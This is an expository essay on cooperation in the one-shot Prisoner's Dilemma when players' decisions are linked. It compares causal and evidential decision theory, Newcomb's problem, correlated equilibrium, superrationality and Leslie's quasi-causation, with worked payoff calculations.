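# Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players' decisions are linked

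## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the ways two decisions can be linked

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each gets more by defecting, yet both get less when both defect than when both cooperate. Historians of the game usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, they receive token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts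 as defecting.

### The game and its one equilibrium

Four payoffs define the game. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the row player's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

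| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Repetition, reputation and altruism can each make cooperation the better choice, but they do so by replacing this game with a different one, so they don't solve the puzzle about linked decisions.

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. Defection is the best response to cooperation, because it yields 5 rather than 3, and to defection, because it yields 1 rather than 0. One move strictly dominates another if it does better against every move the opponent might make, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. To reach this conclusion, players need to know only the order of their own payoffs.

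A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. If both defect, either player loses by switching alone. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Defection still has the higher expected payoff when a player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Defecting has an expected payoff of 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q. The difference is 1 + q, which is always at least 1. Both calculations use the same q, on the assumption that a player's own choice has no bearing on how likely the other is to cooperate. That assumption is open to question when the two decisions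 are linked, meaning that some relation between them makes one informative about the other. A linked player should perhaps use a different probability for each move, though there may be good reasons to keep using one.

### Playing against an exact copy

The clearest case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a one-shot game against an exact copy of oneself in the same situation. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

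Whatever one twin does, the other does too. That rules out the two cells of the table in which the moves differ and leaves only mutual cooperation, at 3 each, and mutual defection, at 1 each. Put like that, the choice looks easy. (The copying has to extend to everything that settles the choice. If each twin tossed a coin of her own, all four outcomes would be possible again.)

Yet the dominance argument still seems to hold. The twin is making her choice in the other room, the player cannot affect it, and defecting pays more whichever move she makes. Replying that the 5 is unattainable does not fully answer the argument, which is only that a player who cooperates would have done better by defecting, not that anyone will get the 5. Much of the disagreement between decision theories is over whether a comparison with an outcome that cannot occur should guide a choice. Causal decision theory,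 which counts only what an act causes, recommends defecting against the twin. Evidential decision theory, which treats the act as evidence, and the logical theories, which treat it as the output of a shared computation, recommend cooperating.

Exact copies may sound strange, but Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a reason to consider them, because less exact replicas can also be useful for prediction. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about a chooser who faces a reliable predictor, and Lewis traces the twins to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on it. Lewis observes that a replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, but it might also be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and even a poor replica may have some power to predict its original. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as one's fellow prisoner. An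 exact twin is therefore the extreme case on a scale that also includes ordinary opponents, though some of them may rank low on it.

### Three kinds of link

Two players' decisions can match for quite different reasons, and how much we can learn from the twin case about other cases depends on why they match.

In a **causal** link, one player's decision affects the other's. Suppose the first player writes down her move and the second reads it before choosing. He has four possible plans: always cooperate, always defect, copy her move, or do the opposite. If she could count on him to copy, she would cooperate, because she would get 3 rather than the 1 she would get by defecting. But he does better by defecting whatever she does. If she cooperates, he gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and if she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She foresees that he will defect, so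 she defects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players move in sequence. David Hume gave the same reasoning long before game theory. In his example, two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart both lose their harvests because neither expects the other to repay a day's help.

When each player can see the other's plan, the two plans may not determine a single pair of moves. If one player plans to copy the other's move and the other plans to do the opposite, no pair of moves fits both plans. If both plan to copy, two pairs do. Nigel Howard avoided this problem by arranging plans in levels, so that a plan may depend only on plans from the level below. He found that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in which one player copies, and the other cooperates with a copier and defects against anyone with a different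 plan. A copier who switches plans gets at most 1 instead of 3. However, a player may still gain by abandoning the visible plan when it is time to move. This problem does not arise in games between programs that read each other's code, because each program executes the code that the other has read.

A **common cause** can link two decisions even when neither influences the other. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the example of two players who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches will think the two are likely to act alike, but won't be able to guess how. School is only one such source. In the paper's abstract, Aumann uses the word "information" to cover experience, upbringing and genetic makeup.

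As an invented example, suppose the school is equally likely to teach cooperation or defection, and each graduate follows the lesson nine times in ten, independently of the other. An onlooker who doesn't know the lesson starts by giving each graduate a 0.5 chance of cooperating. After seeing one cooperate, the onlooker should raise the chance for the other to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). An onlooker who knows that the school taught cooperation puts the chance at 0.9 both before and after seeing what the first graduate did. The lesson "screens off" one decision from the other, which means that the decisions give no information about each other to anyone who already knows the lesson, presumably including the graduates themselves.

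Two decisions have a **logical** link when they are outputs of the same computation on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too, barring a fault in the circuits, though neither calculator affects the other. They argue that the link doesn't require a common cause, such as the shared history of any two calculators on Earth, because calculators built by humans and by aliens who had discovered arithmetic separately would agree just as well. They also distinguish the link from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a different colour for the one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

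The words "on the same input" matter in that definition because perfect copies can act differently when their inputs differ. For example, a program might cooperate when its instructions label it player 1 and defect when they label it player 2. If two copies of it play each other, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 5.

Real pairs of players are usually linked in more than one way. Two copies of a program have a common origin and also run the same function, so the match between their choices can be described in terms of either link. Lewis describes the prisoner's replica as a process that predicts his choice and is causally independent of it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the outputs of two such processes must agree as a matter of logic, provided neither makes an error. Observing how often copies agree cannot decide between the two descriptions, because both are consistent with perfect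 agreement.

### Why correlation alone leaves both players defecting

Game theory has a standard tool for players whose choices are correlated, and one might hope that it delivers cooperation here. Aumann introduced the idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, present it through a mediator, which may as well be a machine. The mediator draws a pair of moves from a probability distribution p that both players know, then tells each player privately which move to make. Neither hears the other's recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, given that the other obeys. For player 1, with payoff u, that means

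Σₖ p(j, k) · u(j, k) ≥ Σₖ p(j, k) · u(i, k)

for every recommendation j and every alternative i, where k runs over the moves the mediator might have recommended to player 2. The same condition applies to player 2.

In some games this helps considerably. In Chicken, each player can yield or dare. In Aumann's example, each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", and obeys. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so obeying is worth 4 on average and daring 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5. Without a mediator, no Nash equilibrium gives both players more than 4⅔.

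In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator's recommendations do not produce cooperation. In the proof, p(CC) is the probability that the mediator recommends cooperation to both players, and p(CD) is the probability that it recommends cooperation to player 1 and defection to player 2.

1. Player 1 obeys "cooperate" only if p(CC)(3 − 5) + p(CD)(0 − 1) ≥ 0; both brackets are negative, so p(CC) = p(CD) = 0.
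2. By the same argument for player 2, p(DC) = 0, and therefore p(DD) = 1.

The conclusion does not depend on the particular numbers, since R − T and S − P are negative in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reaches the same conclusion for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, provided that the table already includes any damage to a player's reputation. Aumann's own illustration uses payoffs of 6, 2, 1 and 0, so a coin toss that picks which player defects while the other cooperates would give each an average of 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. The players still cannot achieve this average, because the one picked to cooperate gains by defecting.

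Forges and Ray discuss a game with three moves per player in which it helps if the players can commit to the device before they hear its advice. The game's only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. If both commit in advance to a device that mixes three outcomes, each expects 4, and a player who opts out while the other stays in expects at most 8/3. Committing in advance does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who opts out and defects gains 2 whenever the device would have made both cooperate, gains 1 whenever it would have made only that player cooperate, and loses nothing otherwise.

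Aumann proved a theorem that extends this failure to more cases. If the players start from the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given his or her information, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such players defect, whatever schooling or upbringing has made them alike.

The theorem depends on how Aumann treats a player's own choice. When he asks whether a player would gain by disobeying, he changes that player's move and its payoff but keeps the player's information fixed, and therefore also the probabilities of what the other player will do. He saw that this might look odd, since a player's information in his model includes the player's own choice. He answered that the player conditions on the information that led to the choice, not on the choice itself. This is clearly right for a mediator's advice.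 If a mediator always recommends cooperation to both players, the recommendations always match, but a player who disobeys gets 5 because the other has received the same advice as before and follows it. Twins who follow the same reasoning also always match, but if one twin's reasoning leads her to defect, she will find that her copy has defected too. The correlation is perfect in both cases, so whether a link makes cooperation the better choice must depend on something other than the correlation's strength.

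## The causal view: defect even against an exact copy

Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because a player who follows it holds fixed everything her choice does not cause, including the copy's move. Its defenders accept that two copies who follow this advice end up worse off than two who ignore it, but they deny that this makes it bad advice.

### Holding the other move fixed

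Philosophers have formulated the theory in several ways. David Lewis's version, from 1981, relies on what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full description of how the things a player cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She is usually unsure which hypothesis is true, so she gives each a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives Lewis's formula for the expected utility of an act A as

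U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(Kᵢ & A)

where each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis and u(Kᵢ & A) is the utility of doing A if that hypothesis is true. Evidential decision theory would use P(Kᵢ | A), the probability of the hypothesis given the act, in place of P(Kᵢ). In Lewis's formula the probabilities stay the same whichever act the player is considering. She therefore gives an act no credit for being a sign that a favourable hypothesis is true.

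Twins in separate rooms cannot affect each other, so the player needs to consider only two hypotheses, that the twin cooperates whatever she does or that the twin defects whatever she does. If she gives the first a probability of q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, just as against a stranger, so defecting is better by 1 + q. The strength of the link is not part of the calculation. If q is 0.5, defecting is better by 1.5 whether she thinks the two moves have a 50%, 80% or 100% chance of matching. A stronger link means that she would learn more from her own choice, but the calculation does not use what she would learn.

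The value of q can change while she deliberates. As she becomes convinced that she will defect, she should also become convinced that her twin will, so q falls towards 0. Defection's lead then shrinks from 1.5 to 1, but it never disappears, so she has no reason to change her mind.

Two exact copies who reason in this way both defect and get 1 each, even though they know they are perfectly linked. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce 2016) gives the standard defence of their choice, the dominance argument. In the encyclopedia's terms, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it would be good news about the twin but would not cause the twin to cooperate.

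### Newcomb's problem

Many of the arguments for and against the causal theory come from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this, but not what the prediction was.

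| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more in either column and the choice cannot change what is in the boxes. The evidential calculation favours taking one. For a predictor that is right nine times in ten, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates an expected value of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

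The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports taking both boxes with a story about a friend who helped to fill them. She knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The chooser knows this in advance and can follow the advice without looking at the signal, so it makes no difference whether the friend exists. The story works equally well for twins, because anyone who had seen the twin's move would tell the player to defect, whichever move it was.

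Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, rejects this kind of argument. Neal (2026) reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Ahmed thinks a chooser who learns the relevant facts faces a different problem. Her choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns those facts, so the better choice may change once she does. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no practical difference is already assuming that the evidential theory is wrong. The friend's advice is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already lean towards the causal theory, but it does show that an evidential theorist must turn down an option she knows any well-informed friend would recommend.

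According to Jordan Howard Sobel, a defender of the causal theory, even a perfect predictor is not a conclusive reason to take only one box. Someone certain of getting the million would still have done better by taking both.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoners and Newcomb's chooser face the same problem. He first changed the prisoners' payoffs to match Newcomb's. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner declines his thousand. Nothing a prisoner does affects whether he gets his own million. The same is true of Newcomb's chooser, except that her million depends on a prediction that she will decline the thousand. Lewis then had to show that another prisoner's choice can take the place of the prediction.

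Lewis did this by removing features of the prediction that he thought inessential. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no influence on it. Making it early is only one way to ensure that. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that the money depends on the outcome of some process and that this outcome could justify one. Simulation is such a process, and a fellow prisoner in the same predicament is a simulation of sorts, though often a crude one.

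A partner who is barely better than a coin toss as a guide to one's own choice is enough to make the evidential and causal theories disagree. Lewis averaged the chance that the predictive process is right if the chooser takes the thousand and the chance that it is right if she declines it. With these sums of money, the theories disagree as soon as that average exceeds 0.5005.

If the identification is correct, anyone who would decline the thousand because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a similar enough partner, and anyone who would take both boxes should defect however similar the partner is. Lewis himself held the second view. The identification favours neither side, but it makes the dispute harder to dismiss. Critics had complained that Newcomb's problem was too strange to teach us anything, whereas Lewis wrote that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real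 life".

### Is it really the same problem?

Sobel objected in 1985 that some Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the players are almost certain to act alike are not Newcomb problems. A player might be 99% sure that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that the other player will. She is then about 98% sure that their moves will match. Yet if she cooperated, she would still think the other player had only a 1% chance of cooperating, because her choice is no evidence about his.

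Sobel's distinction is a good one, but it does little to weaken Lewis's argument. On Lewis's measure, the other player's reliability in this example is the average of 0.99 and 0.01, which is 0.5, no better than chance. Lewis had already said that the two theories agree in such cases, and that one might still call them versions of Newcomb's problem. The link he had in mind is a similarity in how the players reason, which a high probability of matching moves does not guarantee.

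José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that the prisoners face a Newcomb problem only if each is confident that the other is a good replica. But a player with that confidence, he objected, regards two of the four outcomes as practically impossible, so she can no longer believe that she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis's defenders answer that he never required high confidence. If the replica is only 0.51 reliable, all four outcomes remain realistic possibilities. The objection is stronger for exact twins, who can rule out two of the outcomes, but it would equally disqualify Newcomb's own problem whenever the predictor is nearly perfect.

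Bermúdez later argued from the distinction between games and individual decisions. In a game, players choose without knowing what the others have chosen, whereas Newcomb's predictor more or less knows what the chooser will do. The predictor also has no preferences among the outcomes. His critics reply that a reliable forecast need not be knowledge, and that a predictor can prefer being right to being wrong. Neal considers the dispute to be only about terminology. Whatever we call the situation, the players still have to decide what to do, and the causal and evidential theories recommend different choices.

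Neal has a different reservation about identifying the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor examines one particular person, whereas a prisoner's choice predicts his partner's no better than it predicts the choice of anyone else of the same type. Neal therefore compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills the opaque box for everybody if most people would take one box, and for nobody otherwise. A chooser who considers herself typical will still treat her own choice as evidence about the majority, and so about the box. But those who take both boxes are always $1,000 richer than those who take one, because the opaque box is in the same state for everyone. The comparison fits ordinary partners better than exact copies, because a copy's choice predicts that of one particular person.

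### The symmetry argument

An older argument for cooperation does not mention predictors. Anatol Rapoport put it forward in the 1960s, and Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) quotes a clear statement of it by J. V. Howard from 1988. Howard supposes that two players, Row and Column, are completely rational and know everything about the situation, including each other's rationality. Column is therefore very like Row and in the same position, so Column will decide whatever Row decides, just as two good students given the same sum will reach the same answer. Each gets 3 (2 in Howard's version) if Row cooperates and 1 if Row defects, so Row should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

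The students, however, agree because both get the sum right. If one made a slip, the other's answer would not change to match. Similarly, shared rationality guarantees that Row and Column will both make whichever move is rational. It doesn't guarantee that Column would join Row in making the other one. But Row has to compare both moves to find out which is rational, and the symmetry argument assumes that Column would switch whenever Row did. According to a reply associated with the game theorist Ken Binmore, this assumption excludes the case that needs examining, in which one player deviates and the other does not.

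In a passage from 1987 that LaVictoire and colleagues also quote, Binmore argued that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise rational players are like the bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if only the others had played correctly. Rational behaviour, he thought, should include the ability to exploit an opponent's bad play. Against a cooperator, that means taking the 5. (In the same passage he suggested that machines could exchange descriptions of their own programs before playing, which would give each player a causal influence on the other that the twins lack.)

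Binmore's reply works against an argument from shared rationality, but it works less well when the players are exact copies. Lewis noted that partners may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. Exact copies are alike in this way, so if one slips, the other does too. Column would then match Row on either move, and Howard's "whatever he eventually decides" would be literally true. A causal theorist can still say that Row's slip does not cause Column's, and that Row should therefore hold Column's move fixed, but this is the causal theory itself, which needs a separate defence.

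### Why cooperating twins end up richer

The best-known objection to the causal theory is the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" Twins who cooperate get 3 each, while twins who follow the causal theory defect and get 1 each. If the only aim is a high payoff, the cooperators seem to be reasoning better than the defectors.

Causal theorists answer that the cooperators and defectors had different opportunities. A player whose twin cooperates can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so each cooperator gave up 2. A player whose twin defects can get 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so each defector got as much as they could. The textbook chapter offers an analogy with two buttons, labelled "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the button that matches one's hair pays a million to people with blonde hair and a thousand to people with dark hair. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" leaves with a million, but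 that is no reason for a dark-haired person to press it.

The answer is most convincing when the link is imperfect. Neal imagines drawing pairs of players at random from one population in which some fraction cooperates. On average, the cooperators end up poorer than the defectors. Cooperators can do better only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and players are paired with others from their own group. The invented school from the previous section, whose graduates follow its lesson nine times in ten, is an example if it taught half of all pairs to cooperate and the other half to defect.

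| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs taught to cooperate** | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| **Pairs taught to defect** | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| **All pairs together** | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Cooperators do better overall only because most of them went to school with other cooperators. Among people with the same schooling, defectors do much better. Players can no longer change their schooling when they choose, so Neal concludes that defection is still right. He suggests that any remaining discomfort is a moral feeling about players who care only about money.

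With exact copies, this support disappears. Each pair is its own group, and both players in it always make the same move. The records would contain cooperators who got 3 and defectors who got 1, but no defector who got 5, so there would be no example of what the cooperators had missed. The hair-colour analogy is also weaker here, because hair colour does not depend on how a person reasons about buttons, while the twin's move comes from the same reasoning as the player's own. The causal theorist's claim about missed opportunities may still be true, but it rests entirely on a judgement about what would have happened if one copy alone had acted differently.

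Causal theorists can concede part of the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before meeting the predictor, although taking one box remains irrational. Similarly, suppose a person expects to be copied and then to play against her copy. By causal standards, she should make herself a cooperator before the copying, because both copies will inherit the disposition and each will get 3 instead of 1. After the copying, she should defect by the same standards. These recommendations are consistent because the earlier choice affects both copies and the later one affects only her own move. But she would do better to become someone who ignores the later recommendation.

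Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns this contrast between theories and acts into a formula. Instead of asking which act is best, he asks what people would earn on average if a policy-maker could set the decision theory that everyone follows. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may respond to a person's theory as well as to facts such as age and education. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a "both boxes" prediction rises when people follow the causal theory rather than the evidential one. If the evidential theory recommends one box, the causal theory earns more only when

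Δ < x / z

where x is the small prize and z the large one. With Newcomb's sums, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at facts that the theory does not affect, Δ is 0 and the causal theory earns $1,000 more per person. If the theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and the evidential theory earns $999,000 more.

Exact twins resemble the second case, since setting the theory for both also sets both moves. This goes beyond Sjölander's model, in which agents act independently. A causal theorist can accept the result and still defend defection, because a policy-maker who installs a theory in both twins causes both moves, while each twin's choice causes only her own. The "richer" objection is therefore much stronger as a point about which theory to give a pair of copies than as a point about what one of them should do.

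Neal defends taking both boxes when a predictor relies on statistics about similar people. But he thinks the causal theory recommends one box if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts in detail. He assumes such a simulation would be conscious, so the chooser could not tell whether she was real or simulated. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real, but puts $1 million in the real person's box if she is simulated. If both are equally likely, one box is better by an expected $499,500 on a purely causal calculation.

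This argument depends on the simulated chooser wanting the real one to be rich, so it doesn't extend to copies who each care about their own payoff. Neal states that assumption and grants that without it the causal theory again recommends taking both boxes. Ordinary twins each want a high payoff for themselves, and a twin who has forgotten which of the two she is still does better by defecting. If both cared only about what the original receives, and neither knew which of them was the original, cooperating would be better by (3 − 2q)/2, which is at least 0.5 for any q. But they would then want the same thing, so they would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

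## The evidential view: cooperate because your choice is evidence of the other's

In evidential decision theory, a player estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, first supposing that she herself cooperates and then supposing that she defects. If the two players tend to act alike, the first probability is higher. The difference can be large enough to give cooperating the higher expected payoff, even though she would do better by defecting if the other player's move were fixed.

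In this theory the expected value of an act A is

V(A) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | A) · u(oⱼ)

where each oⱼ is a possible outcome, u(oⱼ) is its utility, and P(oⱼ | A) is the probability of that outcome given that the player does A. She chooses the act with the highest value. An exact twin is certain to match her, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1, and she cooperates. She need not believe that she has any influence on her twin.

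The player must be unsure what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the theory leaves out any act she gives a probability of 0. Nobody can calculate what is likely given an event with probability 0, so a player who is already certain she will defect cannot use the formula to find a reason to cooperate.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that a player can estimate the probabilities from records of what similar agents observed, did and received when they faced the same decision, without finding out what causes what. A player who had only the overall records of the invented school's graduates would therefore cooperate. But the method also accounts for what each agent observed, so a graduate who remembers her own lesson should consult only the records of people who learned the same lesson, and defect.

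### How strong the link must be

Suppose a player thinks that the other will match her with probability p, whichever move she makes. Then

V(cooperate) = pR + (1 − p)S

V(defect) = pP + (1 − p)T

and cooperating has the higher value when

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 5 − 4p for defecting, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. If p is 0.8, cooperating is better by 2.4 to 1.8. If p is 0.7, defecting is slightly better, by 2.2 to 2.1.

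The threshold is above one half in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P. It is also always below 1, so an evidential reasoner who is certain of a match will cooperate whatever the payoffs. Its exact value depends heavily on the payoffs. In the million-dollar version, T − S is $1,001,000 and R − P is $999,000, so the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 0.5005, the figure Lewis gave for Newcomb's problem. An evidential reasoner who thought a partner 60% likely to match her would therefore cooperate in the million-dollar game and defect in the one with smaller, more even payoffs.

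A match can also be more likely after one move than after the other. Neal describes a Newcomb predictor that is right about 20% of those who take one box and 90% of those who take both. Someone who takes one box will probably get nothing, yet under the evidential theory she should take it, because her chance of a million is 20% if she takes one box and only 10% if she takes both. Her confidence in a match matters less in this case than how much her choice changes what she should expect.

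The computer scientist Paul Christiano measures that change directly:

C = P(they cooperate | I cooperate) − P(they cooperate | I defect)

C is 1 for exact twins and 0 for players whose choices are no evidence of each other's. In Christiano's game, two civilisations that will never meet again each send one player. Cooperating raises a player's own risk of death by one percentage point, and defecting raises the other player's by two. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate when 2C is greater than 1, that is, when C exceeds 0.5.

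This works because each move in his game adds the same risk whatever the other player does. The million-dollar game has the same structure, and there C need only exceed 0.001. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so C alone may not determine which choice is better. Suppose C is 0.4. If the other player's chance of cooperating is 0.9 when she cooperates and 0.5 when she defects, defecting has the higher expected payoff, 3 compared with 2.7. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.1, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, 1.5 compared with 1.4.

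*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* finds the limits of this effect. Alice gives a probability of α to Bob's decision being bound to match hers. If it is not bound, she thinks he will cooperate with probability γ. For these payoffs she should cooperate when

α > (1 + γ) / (3 + γ).

In this model α equals C. The threshold is 1/3 if an unlinked Bob would certainly defect and rises to 1/2 if he would certainly cooperate, because defecting gains more against a cooperator. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, the threshold does not depend on γ and is always 1/3.

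Christiano thinks C is very hard to estimate between strangers and could be extremely small. He suggests that a player should cooperate when K + C exceeds roughly 0.5, where K is the weight she gives to the other's survival relative to her own. C can therefore be below 0.5 if the players care somewhat about each other.

### Superrationality

*Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter 1985) compares the players to two pupils who are both dividing 507 by 13. J. V. Howard also compares them to pupils doing the same sum. If reasoning alone settles the answer, all rational players will make the same move, and they do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect. Hofstadter's version of the symmetry argument therefore needs no estimate of how alike two players are.

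Each player must also count on the others to see this. Hofstadter defines superrational thinkers recursively, as those who take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. Each counts on the others to be rational, to count on everyone else's rationality, and so on. He thinks they can deal with the whole regress at once by recognising that their situation is symmetric.

Superrationality assumes much more than evidential reasoning does. An evidential reasoner needs only a high enough chance that the players will choose alike, which could come from a shared upbringing or even from shared mistakes. Hofstadter's players need the problem to have a single rational answer, and each must be sure that the others will find it. They can then treat matching choices as certain without knowing anything else about one another. Superrationality gives them no reason to cooperate if they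 lack that assurance, whereas an evidential reasoner might still have one.

Hofstadter also allows for players who randomise. If both cooperate with the same probability x, each expects

3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x²

which rises all the way from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1. Superrational players therefore cooperate for certain. The answer depends on the payoffs, though. If T + S were greater than 2R, they would do better by sometimes defecting, because the average from one player exploiting the other would exceed the reward for mutual cooperation.

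He would cooperate even if the other player's answer were already in a sealed envelope. Suppose someone has written 49 as the answer to the division, notices the slip and changes it to 39. She doesn't think this changes the answers in other people's envelopes, only her belief about what they are. The example shows how a choice can be evidence of something it does not affect, though it is open to the earlier objection that one pupil's slip does not change the other's answer.

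Hofstadter argues that choosing to defect undermines a player's reasons for defecting. The more compelling she finds the argument for defection, the surer she should be that the others have accepted it too. She can then no longer hope to get 5, but the dominance argument doesn't depend on that hope.

Expecting others to think as you do can also spread doubt. Hofstadter tried the game on his friends, and most of them defected. He describes a puzzle that one friend, the mathematician Bob Wolf, devised in reply. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. A player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which gives her more reason to waver. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". She should push if she thinks each of the other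 nineteen independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. The temptation is weaker than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since nobody gains by pushing when all the others hold back, but a small doubt can still destroy cooperation.

### Ensuring what one does not cause

The philosopher John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), argues that "evidence" is too weak a word for the relation between a player and her copy. He imagines a perfectly symmetric, deterministic universe in which he has a mirror-image double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too. Leslie does not cause the second death, because his double's arm throws the second stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causation", which works in both directions and is compatible with each throw having ordinary causes.

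In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Leslie faces a computer replica of himself on a screen. He wins a million minutes of freedom if both cooperate and a thousand if both defect. He waves his arms and makes sudden feints, and the replica copies every movement, so he thinks it would be foolish to defect on the small chance that the replica will fail to copy him just once.

Leslie replies to the dominance argument by replacing the replica with an actor who imitates him, with occasional errors. All four outcomes are possible, and defecting gives the better result in each column of the table. But anyone who defected for that reason would be ignoring that the actor will almost certainly copy the move. Leslie thinks defecting against the replica for that reason is the same mistake. A causal theorist would accept the point about the actor, whose move the player does influence, but deny that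 it applies to the replica. The analogy supports Leslie's reply only if ensuring an outcome without causing it should count in a decision, which is the point in dispute.

Quasi-causation can be imperfect. Leslie would still cooperate with a replica that matched him 92% of the time, and he rejects Nozick's assumption that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. These judgements depend on the large prizes in his examples. If defecting on a cooperator added only one minute to the million minutes earned by mutual cooperation, and mutual defection earned only one minute, any match rate above 50.00005% would favour cooperating. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a 60% match would not be enough.

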